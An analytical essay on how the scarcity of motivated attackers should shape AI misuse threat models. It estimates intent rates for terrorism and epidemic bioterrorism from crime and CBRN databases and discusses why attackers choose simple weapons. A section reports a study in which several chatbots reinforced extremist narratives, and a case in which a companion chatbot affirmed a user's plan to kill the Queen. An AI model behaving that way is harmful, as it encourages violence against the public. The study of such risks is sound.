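# How the scarcity of motivated attackers should shape AI misuse threat models

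## Where do attackers enter an estimate of AI misuse risk?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate images, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Fraudsters already use AI, though nobody has good figures on how much harm results. But no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so anyone estimating the likelihood of one must build the estimate from parts.

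An estimate of misuse risk usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what chance of success and what damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes threat modeling as finding concrete, plausible routes from an AI system's abilities to severe harm, including what kinds of people might take them. In practice, developers put much of their effort into studying the abilities. They run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do or explain things that an attacker would need. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible. If it does well, the developer adds safeguards, which hinder misuse or help detect it.

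The developer uses such tests to estimate the model's uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. Some researchers measure uplift directly, in trials where one group of volunteers has an AI system and another has only the internet. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education "if they were to try" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A test of the model cannot determine how many of these people would try.

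### From ability to expected harm

A capability score is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out. Their own models of cyberattack multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, makes a cruder cut, between how many actors will be capable of mass harm and how many will be willing. Willingness itself has two parts, because a person who wants to kill many people still has to settle on a means. Put together, these give a product of five factors:

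*expected harm per year = people able to carry out the attack × intent rate × chance they choose this method × chance of success × damage per success*

The intent rate is the share of a population that begins a serious attempt at a given harm in a year. Only people who make such an attempt are attackers. The first factor counts everyone who could make one, which is a far larger group. Ability here means having the technical competence to do the work if nobody interfered. The chance of success accounts for what can still go wrong in a real attempt, from careless mistakes to arrest.

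An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose 100,000 people could build a certain weapon. Each year, one in a million of them attempts mass killing, one in ten of those attackers chooses this weapon, one in five of those attempts succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 20 a year. Now suppose an AI system raises the number of people who could build the weapon to a million. The table gives expected deaths under different assumptions about the 900,000 additional people and about the choice of weapon.

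| Assumption | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people able (the start) | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 able, all other factors as before | 200 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 able, newcomers have a tenth of the original intent rate | 38 | 1.9 |
| The same, and newcomers succeed only one time in 20 | 24.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 able, newcomers have three times the original intent rate | 560 | 28 |
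| 1,000,000 able, original intent rate, but three attackers in ten now choose this weapon | 600 | 30 |

A tenfold rise in ability gives a tenfold rise in risk only when the other factors stay the same. Multiplying averages works if the factors are unrelated. If the newly able differ from the already able, one has to calculate the product for each group and add the results. The table also counts deaths by one weapon only. When an attacker uses the new weapon instead of a gun, deaths from the new weapon rise but gun deaths fall, so the net rise in deaths is smaller than any of these multiples. How much smaller depends on how much deadlier the new weapon is.

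Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 the company's models may have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. That would double or triple the expected harm from people who were going to try anyway. The measurements don't cover whether more people would try, or whether they would choose biology.

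Those attacker terms are also hard to pin down. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about one cyberattack scenario, the experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than for probabilities. Probabilities vary less partly because they cannot exceed one. Still, an estimate can look precise about the technology while being very uncertain about the attackers. A modeller can't safely drop the attacker terms, because across the study's nine scenarios, all four factors contributed to the rise in risk from AI and none dominated.

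### The scarcity argument and the uplift argument

David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism, and part of his answer is that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The record in biology is consistent with this. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and more people have advanced training now than in 2001, yet the anthrax letters of that year, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. If a lack of skill were the main limit on attacks, we would expect more attacks as more people were trained.

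The scarcity argument also claims that the few people who do want to hurt others prefer simple means. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Luca Righetti, 2025) collects the reasons. Most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible. Many want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination gets it with far less trouble than an engineered virus, which might also infect the attacker's own side. Persistence, meaning how long an attacker keeps working on an attempt before giving up or switching to something easier, also matters. Someone who loses interest after a month won't finish a weapon that takes a year to make, however talented they are. On this view, a lack of ability was seldom what prevented attacks. AI mostly increases the number of people who could carry out attacks they have no wish to carry out, while those who do want to attack already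 have methods that suit them.

Amodei worries a great deal about AI and biological weapons, and he calls this gap between what models make possible and what bad actors are inclined to do "the best objection" to that worry. A process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI system guiding every step. Amodei still considers the gap flimsy protection, and his reasons make up most of the uplift argument.

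One reason is that the people with the motive have so far tended not to be the people with the ability. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. The loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and the discipline to get it. An AI system that could walk an ordinary person through the work would give the loner a virologist's skill. This is a good reply to the point about doctorates, because trained biologists may be the people least inclined to mass murder, so their restraint may not show how newcomers would behave. It supports the row of the invented example in which newcomers have a higher intent rate.

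Righetti assumes the reverse. In a six-factor model of bioterrorism, Righetti sets the rate at which biology PhDs attempt an epidemic attack ten times higher than the rate for science graduates generally, partly because the specialists know the option exists and are more likely to succeed. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill and Righetti about attempts, and people seldom attempt what they expect to fail at. In Righetti's example, someone facing a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone facing three months for a 20% chance. If that is right, an AI system that makes success likelier for novices (people without professional training in the skill an attack needs) could raise their intent rate along with their ability. The scarcity of past attacks would then partly reflect people who never tried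 because they expected to fail. Terrorist groups' use of other technology gives this some support. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, terrorists seldom pioneer technologies but often adopt them capably.

The other reason is that a very small rate multiplied by a very large population is not necessarily small, and with a weapon of mass destruction the motive "only has to materialize once", as Amodei puts it. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe use the term "apocalyptic residual" for the fraction of humanity that would choose mass destruction if it were available, whether out of hatred, delusion or revenge, or as part of an extortion plot. They imagine a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and observe that halving the residual would not halve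 the danger in that world.

Whether this holds depends on how many successful attacks are expected. If attacks are independent and the expected number of successes per year is λ, the chance of at least one success in T years is 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>. The invented example began with λ = 0.002, which gives about a 2% chance over ten years. With ten times as many able people and all else equal, the chance is about 18%. In both cases, halving the intent rate comes close to halving the risk. But if ten successes are expected over the period, halving the rate leaves five, and the chance of at least one is still above 99%. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe this kind of world, where the weapon is so easy to make that scarcity of intent offers almost no protection. How close any real weapon comes to this is an empirical question that their thought experiment cannot answer.

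John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation would survive once thousands or millions of people could end it. The model has two parameters, one for the spread of biotechnology and one for psychology and society. The median survival time was decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for the second parameter. Sotos could draw on a database of biomedical publications for the first parameter, but there is no history of attempts to end civilisation from which to estimate the second, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about people.

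Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but expects the danger to add up across millions of people over a few years.

### Three explanations for the same quiet record

Both arguments start from the rarity of mass-casualty attacks with advanced weapons, which has at least three possible explanations. Few people may want to do mass harm, those who want to may choose other means, or some may choose such weapons but something stops them. People who discuss the risk often shift between these explanations. Righetti notes that the most common account of why epidemic terrorism has not occurred is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. But if difficulty discourages people from trying, the rarity of attempts is poor evidence that few people want to do mass harm.

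It takes all three questions to understand the case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The group wanted to kill on a large scale. It chose biological agents, including anthrax, but failed several times to make them work. It then switched to the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Someone who counted only completed attacks would record this as a chemical case and miss the group's interest in biology.

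AI may also do little about what stops an attacker. Besides a lack of knowledge, attackers can be held back by a lack of manual skill, materials or money, or by the police, so a large uplift in knowledge may change very little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people who seek biological or chemical weapons. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to say whether knowledge is the real barrier.

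Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, has plenty of willing attackers. ChatGPT, which could write fluent emails for them, appeared in November 2022. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found no notable increase in phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre in 2023. An industry group's phishing count dropped suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer two explanations for the figures, neither of which involves a shortage of people willing to commit fraud. They infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, but allow that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

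Removing an obstacle can also change how many people want to try. Specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) expect easier tools to draw new people into fraud. Far more people are tempted by money than by mass killing, so this expectation may not carry over to weapons.

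## How many people try to cause serious harm, and can that number change?

Estimates of the intent rate usually start from base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in a comparable population and period. The best-documented base rate here is for murder. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the American murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 people, or 41 per million, which ties with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. But most murders have little in common with the harms in AI threat models, because so many are personal. In 2025, police agencies that file detailed reports recorded a stranger as the offender for only 2,454 of 15,522 homicide victims, though they did not always know the relationship.

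Mass shootings are a closer measure of how many people try to cause serious harm, but the count depends heavily on the definition. The Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University keep a database of mass killings, which they define as incidents that leave at least four people dead. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) reports that the database had 17 American cases for 2025 by early December, the fewest since its records begin in 2006. The Gun Violence Archive, which also includes shootings whose victims survived, had 381 mass shootings by then. The FBI counts "active shooter" incidents, in which someone tries to kill people with a gun, and excludes those that result from gang violence, domestic disputes or other crimes. WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026) gives 34 such incidents for the year. A modeller's figure for mass attacks in America could therefore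 vary by a factor of 22, depending on the source.

Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports 2,944 terrorist attacks and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, the lowest totals since 2007. European figures are more useful for estimating attempts, because they include attacks that failed or that police stopped. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) collects these figures from member states, and the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026) lists 22 completed attacks, 20 foiled and three failed, in a population of about 450 million. Police also arrested 486 suspects for terrorism-related offences. Some of these offences, such as raising money or spreading propaganda, involve no attack, so arrests overstate the number of attackers.

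Biological cases make up a very small share of recorded terrorism. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek (2022), in *Going Viral*, count 38 among the more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. A second database, which also covers plots and attempts to acquire an agent, had 107 cases by 2017. Not all of the perpetrators wanted to kill. The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon used a biological agent in 1984 to keep people from voting in a local election. About 17% of the cases in the second database had a personal motive, such as a grudge or a delusion.

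| Harm | Place and period | Events | Events per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | United States, 2025 | about 14,000 | 41 |
| Active shooter incidents | United States, 2025 | 34 | 0.1 |
| Terrorist attacks, including foiled and failed | European Union, 2025 | 45 | 0.1 |
| Mass killings | United States, 2025 to early December | 17 | 0.05 |
| Biological terrorism | World, 1970–2019 | 38 | about 0.0001 |

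The figures cover different places and periods, so only their rough sizes are meaningful. Indiscriminate attacks of familiar kinds happen about once a year per ten million people in these rich countries. Biological attacks are hundreds of times rarer, and most did not resemble an attempt to start an epidemic.

### A few offenders commit much of the crime

The table counts events, and the number of people behind them may be smaller, because some people offend repeatedly. In *Ravenous wolves revisited*, Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017) found 73 studies of how unevenly offending is spread across a population and analysed those with sufficiently complete data. In the 15 studies of whole populations, the most active 10% of people accounted for about 66% of crime. In the 27 studies of offenders only, the most active 10% accounted for about 41%. One of the best-known studies in the review followed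 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, and 6% of them had about half of the group's police contacts. The review found much the same pattern for young people and adults, and for the United States and other countries.

Some of this concentration is inevitable, since most people commit no crime. The figure for offenders only is less affected by this. The population figure also relies on official records, because no survey of self-reported offences had complete enough data to include. Those records would exaggerate the concentration if police watch known offenders more closely than other people.

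For crimes that a person can repeat every day for years, the finding means that AI's effect on the average user matters less than how the busiest offenders use it. The finding applies less well to mass violence, because someone who shoots strangers in public usually dies or goes to prison after the first attack. Repetition does matter for biological weapons, though, because an attempt can fail unnoticed, leaving the same people free to try again. If we counted each of Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological agents as a separate decision to attack, we would overestimate how often people make that decision.

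### Four estimates of the intent rate for epidemic terrorism

There has been no epidemic attack to count, so Righetti has to infer the intent rate, which the report calls the "radicalization rate", from other evidence. Righetti first defines what counts as intent. Some people would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would take steps of their own accord to build a pathogen. Righetti counts only the last group, and only those who put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort, because the laboratory work takes at least that long. Righetti measures the rate in attempts per million person-years, which can mean a million people over one year or 100,000 people over ten.

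One method is to take people who pursued CBRN weapons and identify those who would plausibly have wanted an epidemic agent if they could have had one. A database of such cases lists 48 between 1993 and 2024, of which 13 involved something other than a toxin. (Toxins such as ricin don't spread from person to person.) About half of the people whose education is on record had a degree, so Righetti halves the 13 cases to 6.5. He divides that by 21 million science graduates over 30 years and gets roughly one attempt per 100 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. This assumes that two errors cancel out. Many of the 13 would never have wanted an epidemic, but the database probably omits other people who did.

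Righetti also uses a list of groups that Rose Hadshar assembled and judged case by case. It yields about 2.5 likely cases among science graduates since 1970, or one per 450 million person-years. Aum Shinrikyo was the only strong candidate. The six doubtful ones included al-Qaeda, Islamic State and RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that hoped to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentalists. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three groups would double or halve the estimate.

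The next method compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence. Airline pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft at a rate of about one per 3 million pilots per year. Public mass shootings in the United States occurred at a rate of about one per 66 million adults per year between 1976 and 2018. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than either. Righetti judges the closest match to be plots to assassinate an American president, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. This comparison assumes that serious attempts at epidemic terrorism, including those nobody hears about, are about as common as publicly listed plots against presidents.

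The report's main text converts the 32 plots into a rate of 0.1 attempts per million person-years, which looks like a mistake. It divides the plots by 400 million person-years, but American adults accumulate that many in about two years. The appendix spreads the same plots over the whole post-war period, with an average of 175 million adults, and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. That is 0.0025 per million, one-fortieth of the main text's figure.

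A third method estimates how many people hold beliefs that, in extreme form, could justify an epidemic. Righetti includes apocalyptic believers, people who hate humanity, and radical environmentalists who would welcome a smaller population. Pollsters don't survey these groups, so Righetti compares the size of their Reddit forums and the volume of related web searches with those of mainstream movements that have been polled, and arrives at about 450,000 Americans. Only a small share of them would endorse violence, and far fewer would commit it.

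For that last step, Righetti uses other movements as a guide, and very few of their sympathisers act on their beliefs. Righetti estimates that, by coincidence, about 450,000 Americans on the far right also consider political murder justified. The far right produces around 20 attacks and plots a year, one for every 22,000 of these sympathisers, and less than one killing a year. Righetti then assumes that between 10% and 50% of attacks by people with epidemic-friendly beliefs would aim at a pandemic. The median result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million person-years, with a plausible range of 0.006 to 1.7 attempts a year. Righetti treats the method as a lower bound because it misses people without an ideology. A count of extremists would not have included, for example, the anthrax researcher whom investigators suspect of sending the anthrax letters of 2001,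 possibly to win support for a vaccine programme.

Righetti and colleagues asked 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) what share of various groups would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon to kill more than 10,000 people. The central answer was about one in 100,000 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and one in 10 million for non-experts. The answers spread over three orders of magnitude around these figures, and two respondents said one in 1,000.

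Righetti suspects that some people misread the question and uses the survey only as an upper bound, which seems right. Thirty years of American biology doctorates come to about 300,000 people. If one in 100,000 of them made a serious attempt each year, American biologists alone would make three attempts a year. The survey also requires people to distinguish between very small probabilities when nobody can check their answers, which people do badly.

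Righetti settles on 0.3 attempts per million person-years for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else who might manage the work, each with a hundredfold range. The figure for graduates happens to lie midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the results of the first two methods, 0.01 and 0.1. If the appendix's rate for presidential plots replaces the 0.1, the midpoint drops to 0.005, which is still inside Righetti's range. The appendix averages the incident-based and belief-based estimates to get one in a billion, or 0.001 per million.

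The rates in the main text and the appendix lead to very different estimates. Among 20 million science graduates, a rate of 0.03 per million a year means a serious attempt every 20 months, while a rate of 0.001 means one every 50 years. The higher rate would have produced about 18 attempts over the past 30 years. The public record contains far fewer, so the higher rate can only be right if most attempts leave no public trace.

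### What the counts miss

Recorded incidents may greatly understate how many people intend serious harm. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti they felt strongly that the true rate of intent was more than ten a year, over 30 times the recorded rate of incidents. Local police have no duty to report an ideologically motivated plot they have stopped, and agencies may prefer to keep a case quiet. A would-be attacker who loses interest after a few weeks may never be noticed.

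The specialists' figure is an impression, and it is hard to know which cases it includes. An investigator might treat someone who orders castor beans and reads about extraction as a serious case, while a researcher would leave that person out. The same under-reporting factor may not apply to epidemic weapons. A plot that takes months and needs specialised supplies gives other people more chances to notice it. But laboratory equipment has many innocent uses, and Righetti suspects that buying it may attract less attention than buying explosives. If epidemic plots were as under-reported as some specialists think ricin plots are, the estimate from CBRN cases would rise from 0.01 to 0.3 per million, the top of Righetti's range for science graduates.

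How much a database misses depends partly on its rules for what to count. In the European Union, 23 of the 45 attacks counted in 2025 failed or were never carried out, so a list of completed attacks would have left out about half. The two biological databases differ for the same reason. Even very public attacks can be left out. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, Riedman points out that the FBI's list omits the worst school shooting of that year, which took place during morning prayers at a Catholic school in Minneapolis.

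A modeller who raises the estimated number of attempts to allow for hidden ones also has to lower the estimated chance that each succeeds. No epidemic attack has succeeded, so 30 times as many attempts would mean that attempts fail more reliably than they seemed to. The two corrections largely cancel in an estimate of today's risk, but not in an estimate of how AI changes it. Better help could make a difference to people who start and then give up because the work is too hard. The databases miss these people, and there are few of them if hardly anyone starts, but there could be many.

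### How far the number moves

In the United States, the murder rate was 4.4 per 100,000 in 2014, rose to 6.6 in 2020 and 2022, and fell to 4.1 in 2025. Murders fell another 23% in the first half of 2026, according to preliminary FBI figures. The changes can be larger over longer periods. In the figures Righetti uses, the rate of serial killers fell from about one per 3 million American adults per year in the 1980s to one per 20 million in the early 2010s. So the inclination to kill, or at least the number of people who act on it, changes over time. But a 50% change in a few years is still small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about epidemic terrorism.

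When events are rare, much of the year-to-year change in their number is chance. The FBI counted 30 active shooter incidents in 2019, 50 in 2022, 48 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 34 in 2025. The last rise is 42%, but even if the underlying rate had not changed, two such years would differ by ten or more about one time in five. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 48 to 24. In AP News' *Mass killings in 2025 in the US hit the lowest level* (2025), the criminologist James Alan Fox is similarly cautious about the fall in mass killings. He describes it as probably a return to the average after an unusual spike in 2018 and 2019, and would not bet on a further decline.

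Terrorism rises and falls with wars, causes and the fortunes of particular groups. According to figures Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and in about half of them the attackers were inspired by a group they had no connection to. An estimate based on the quiet years would have been too low by a factor of three within a decade.

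Trends in violence also differ by place and type. Vision of Humanity reports that terrorism deaths fell by 28% worldwide in 2025 but rose by 280%, to 57, in Western countries. Deaths are a bad measure of how many people attack, since one attack can account for a large part of a year's total. The press release for the same index, carried by the Australian news agency AAP (2026), gives two figures that relate more directly to attackers: lone actors, who plan and act without an organisation, carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the West, and terrorism investigations of young people have tripled since 2021. The second figure may partly reflect closer police attention. If it also reflects a real increase, the supply of would-be attackers in the West has been growing while murder in America fell to a record low.

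#### Imitation

Publicity can bring attacks closer together in time. Some studies have found that suicides and public shootings become more frequent after heavy media coverage, and Righetti suggests that coverage of a dangerous new virus, or of a first successful attack, could prompt several attempts at once. Ackerman and two colleagues quote an earlier warning that a failed response to a biological attack would encourage others by showing that such attacks work.

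This evidence comes from suicide and guns. A person can copy a shooting within days, using a weapon that may already be in the house, but copying a laboratory project takes months, and many imitators would lose interest along the way. An AI system that shortened the work could make imitation easier, although nobody has data on this. If attackers do imitate one another, attacks are not independent, and the number of past attempts is a poor guide to how many would follow the first success. Calculating the chance of at least one attack would still require a rate for that first success, but the rate would no longer apply afterward.

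#### The test of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was close to a natural experiment. It showed extremists around the world how much damage a contagious disease could do, including to armed forces and rich countries. If biological attacks were rare because terrorists hadn't thought of them, attempts should have increased.

Thomas Harding wrote in *The National* during the pandemic that security officials had detected growing interest in biological weapons among Islamic State members, and that the US Department of Homeland Security thought extremists had made bioterrorism "a popular topic among themselves". But RAND's later *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* concludes that Islamic State and al-Qaeda might pursue such weapons but probably won't, because the work is difficult and they have easier alternatives. Righetti takes the study as evidence that COVID-19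 did not make biological weapons more prominent in the two groups' thinking.

Ackerman and colleagues considered the question separately for each ideology. They expected the pandemic to attract apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists and those on the far right who want society to collapse. They thought it would put off most other groups, because the virus killed people of every religion and nationality and a terrorist group has supporters to lose. They rated each type of group on a five-step scale and changed few ratings, none by more than one step. The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of how many extremists changed their minds.

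The early and late reports can both be right, because the early ones describe talk. Some extremists did try to spread the coronavirus itself, usually by casual or personal contact, which takes no skill and added little to an epidemic already under way. But there was no visible wave of attempts to build a weapon. This absence is fairly good evidence that publicity alone does not turn organised jihadists into bioterrorists. It is weaker evidence about lone actors, who have no supporters to protect and whose abandoned projects would be hard to see. Ackerman and colleagues also note that the effect could come later, if a future apocalyptic group sees the pandemic as proof of what a virus can do.

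### Do chatbots turn users into attackers?

AI could change the intent rate more directly than through publicity, by influencing what people believe and want. A person with a grievance can now discuss it privately for hours with a system that tends to agree, whereas on social media or in an extremist forum, somebody else might object.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how chatbots respond in such conversations. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in London, wrote prompts that imitated users at three stages: first contact with extremist ideas, hardening of existing beliefs, and movement towards action. The prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The researchers gave them to ten chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and "companions" such as Replika, designed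 for friendship or romance. They graded about 1,800 responses for the risk of contributing to radicalisation.

Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Among the nine mainstream systems, about one response in 30 was high-risk, and companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. The average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on, and the systems did not become noticeably more careful when the prompts moved closer to violence. Higher-risk responses were more likely to endorse a harmful story, most commonly a conspiracy theory, than to encourage violence directly. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations down.

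This is good evidence that some chatbots reinforce extreme views, at least in what they write. The experiment had no real users, so it can't show whether anyone would have believed the responses, let alone acted on them. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data links such conversations to real-world action. They also argue that chatbots could help with prevention. A system that dissuades some users might offset one that encourages others, so the net effect could be to increase or decrease the number of attackers.

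The evidence that chatbots affect behaviour consists of individual cases. In 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after long conversations with a Replika "girlfriend" that he believed was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot affirmed his fantasy as it developed into a plan, though it did not openly advocate terrorism. Dukić and colleagues mention other cases in which a chatbot reinforced paranoid beliefs before a user turned violent. The chatbot plausibly mattered in some of these cases, but nobody can observe whether the same person would have found encouragement elsewhere or given up the idea without it.

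Cases like these will also accumulate by coincidence. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. If around one person per ten million carries out an attack each year, as the figures for terrorism and active shooters suggest, we would expect about 50 attackers a year among 500 million users even if chatbots influenced nobody. Many of them would have discussed their grievances with a chatbot, because people discuss all kinds of things with chatbots. To show an effect, researchers would need to find that heavy users attack more often than similar people who don't use chatbots, or that attacks rise where use rises. Murder and mass killings both fell in America while chatbots spread, but this is weak evidence against an effect, because many other things influence those totals and a handful of extra attackers would not noticeably change them.

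Few people who think political murder is justified act on that belief, so persuading more people of it would probably add few attacks. Suppose chatbots persuaded another 45,000 far-right Americans, a tenth more than hold the view now. If the newcomers were as likely to act as the existing sympathisers, that would add about two attacks or plots a year to the present 20. They might well be less committed than people who came to their views through friends or a movement. A chatbot could do more harm by encouraging people who already hold violent views to act on them. The Windsor case looks more like that, and the test conversations included a stage meant to imitate it. Nobody has yet measured whether chatbots change the share of extremists who go on to attack.

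## Why do violent attackers usually choose simple means?

Most attackers pick a weapon they already own or can easily get. Historians of terrorism observe that modern groups use almost only guns and bombs. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) argues that a group's goals and size explain how it chooses between the two. Lone attackers often use even simpler weapons.

### What attackers use

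Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual report behind the European totals above, gives the method for 41 of the 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks of 2025: 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arsons, five shootings, two cases of property damage and one vehicle attack. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and nine of the 12 used a blade. The mix changes from year to year, partly because different movements favour different methods. Arson was the most common method in 2024, with 22 of that year's 58 attacks, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. Left-wing and anarchist attackers, who mostly target buildings and vehicles, were the main users of fire accelerants.

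Terrorist knife attacks have come in two waves. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* (Alruqi, 2026) reports 2,616 attacks with knives, machetes and similar weapons among the 209,706 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2020, or just over 1%. The first wave ran from 1989 to 1997, with many of the attacks in Algeria and sub-Saharan Africa during civil conflicts. The second began in 2014, and about 44% of all the attacks took place between then and the end of 2020. The database attributes 109 of the attacks to lone actors. Three-quarters of these were in Western Europe or North America, and 93 took place from 2014 onwards.

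In the United States, guns are the usual choice. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), from START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 1,306 plots and attacks between January 2023 and July 2024, including terrorism, premeditated hate crimes and planned violence at schools and workplaces. The table shows how often the attacker got as far as using the weapon against a target. Some plots appear in more than one row.

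| Weapon | Plots and attacks | Share of all 1,306 | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 745 | 57% | 42% |
| Incendiary devices | 245 | 19% | 85% |
| Knives and other sharp objects | 124 | 9% | 49% |
| Explosives | 115 | 9% | 26% |
| More than one weapon | 82 | 6% | 30% |

Fewer than 50 of the 1,306 involved CBRN weapons. Guns caused 87% of the victims' deaths.

The same university keeps a database of CBRN events involving violent groups and individuals who act independently of any government. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks and the rest were plots that ended earlier. Righetti reads a slightly different version of the database as 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, 263 of them successful. The figures are so close that Righetti's successes are probably the events that reached an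 attack, so some of the plotters counted as unsuccessful may also have obtained an agent. On Righetti's reading, individuals made 48 attempts to get a biological agent and succeeded in 10.

Even people who seek CBRN weapons tend to choose the simpler kinds. Chemicals featured in 83.5% of the 284 attacks and biological agents in 9.9%, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) attributes 965 deaths to chemical events between 1990 and 2020 and 19 to biological ones. Binder puts deaths from the agents themselves at 546 over a longer period. That figure may be lower because Tin and colleagues counted everyone who died in an event, including people killed by explosives. Either total is small for three decades of attacks worldwide. By comparison, the gun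 attacks in START's data killed 291 people, including some attackers, in one country in 19 months.

### Why simple weapons appeal

A lone attacker usually gets one chance, so a reliable weapon is more useful than a deadlier one that may fail. In the Global Terrorism Database, 90% of attacks with edged weapons count as successful. In START's data, attackers went ahead with 85% of incendiary plots but only 26% of those with explosives. Part of that gap may exist because the data include foiled plots only if someone discovered them, and a person planning arson leaves little to discover. But complexity does seem to hinder attackers. Plots with more than one weapon went ahead only 30% of the time, and those that did killed or injured about 1.6 people each, slightly fewer than attacks with guns. According to the 9/11 Commission, which Righetti cites, al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of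 the September 11 plan because of "its scale and complexity".

Simple weapons also attract less attention. Owning a gun or a car is usually legal in the United States, so police may have no reason to suspect the owner. Trying to make explosives is riskier. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who wanted to attack a prominent public figure in 2025. Their internet searches on how to make explosives led police to them. In START's data, vehicle attacks and gun attacks that got under way both killed or injured about 1.8 people on average. When plots that never became attacks are included, the average is 1.7 for vehicles and 0.8 for guns, because police stopped more than half of the gun plots. But police may have missed many vehicle plots that were never carried out, which would make vehicles look more effective than they are.

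A long project gives the attacker more time to talk. In studies that Righetti cites, between a fifth and a quarter of lone attackers told someone specific details of their plans, and about three-quarters leaked something. But another study found that lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest. Nobody knows how much of that time they spent on anything illegal, but the figure suggests that a slow plot can continue for years if little of it looks suspicious.

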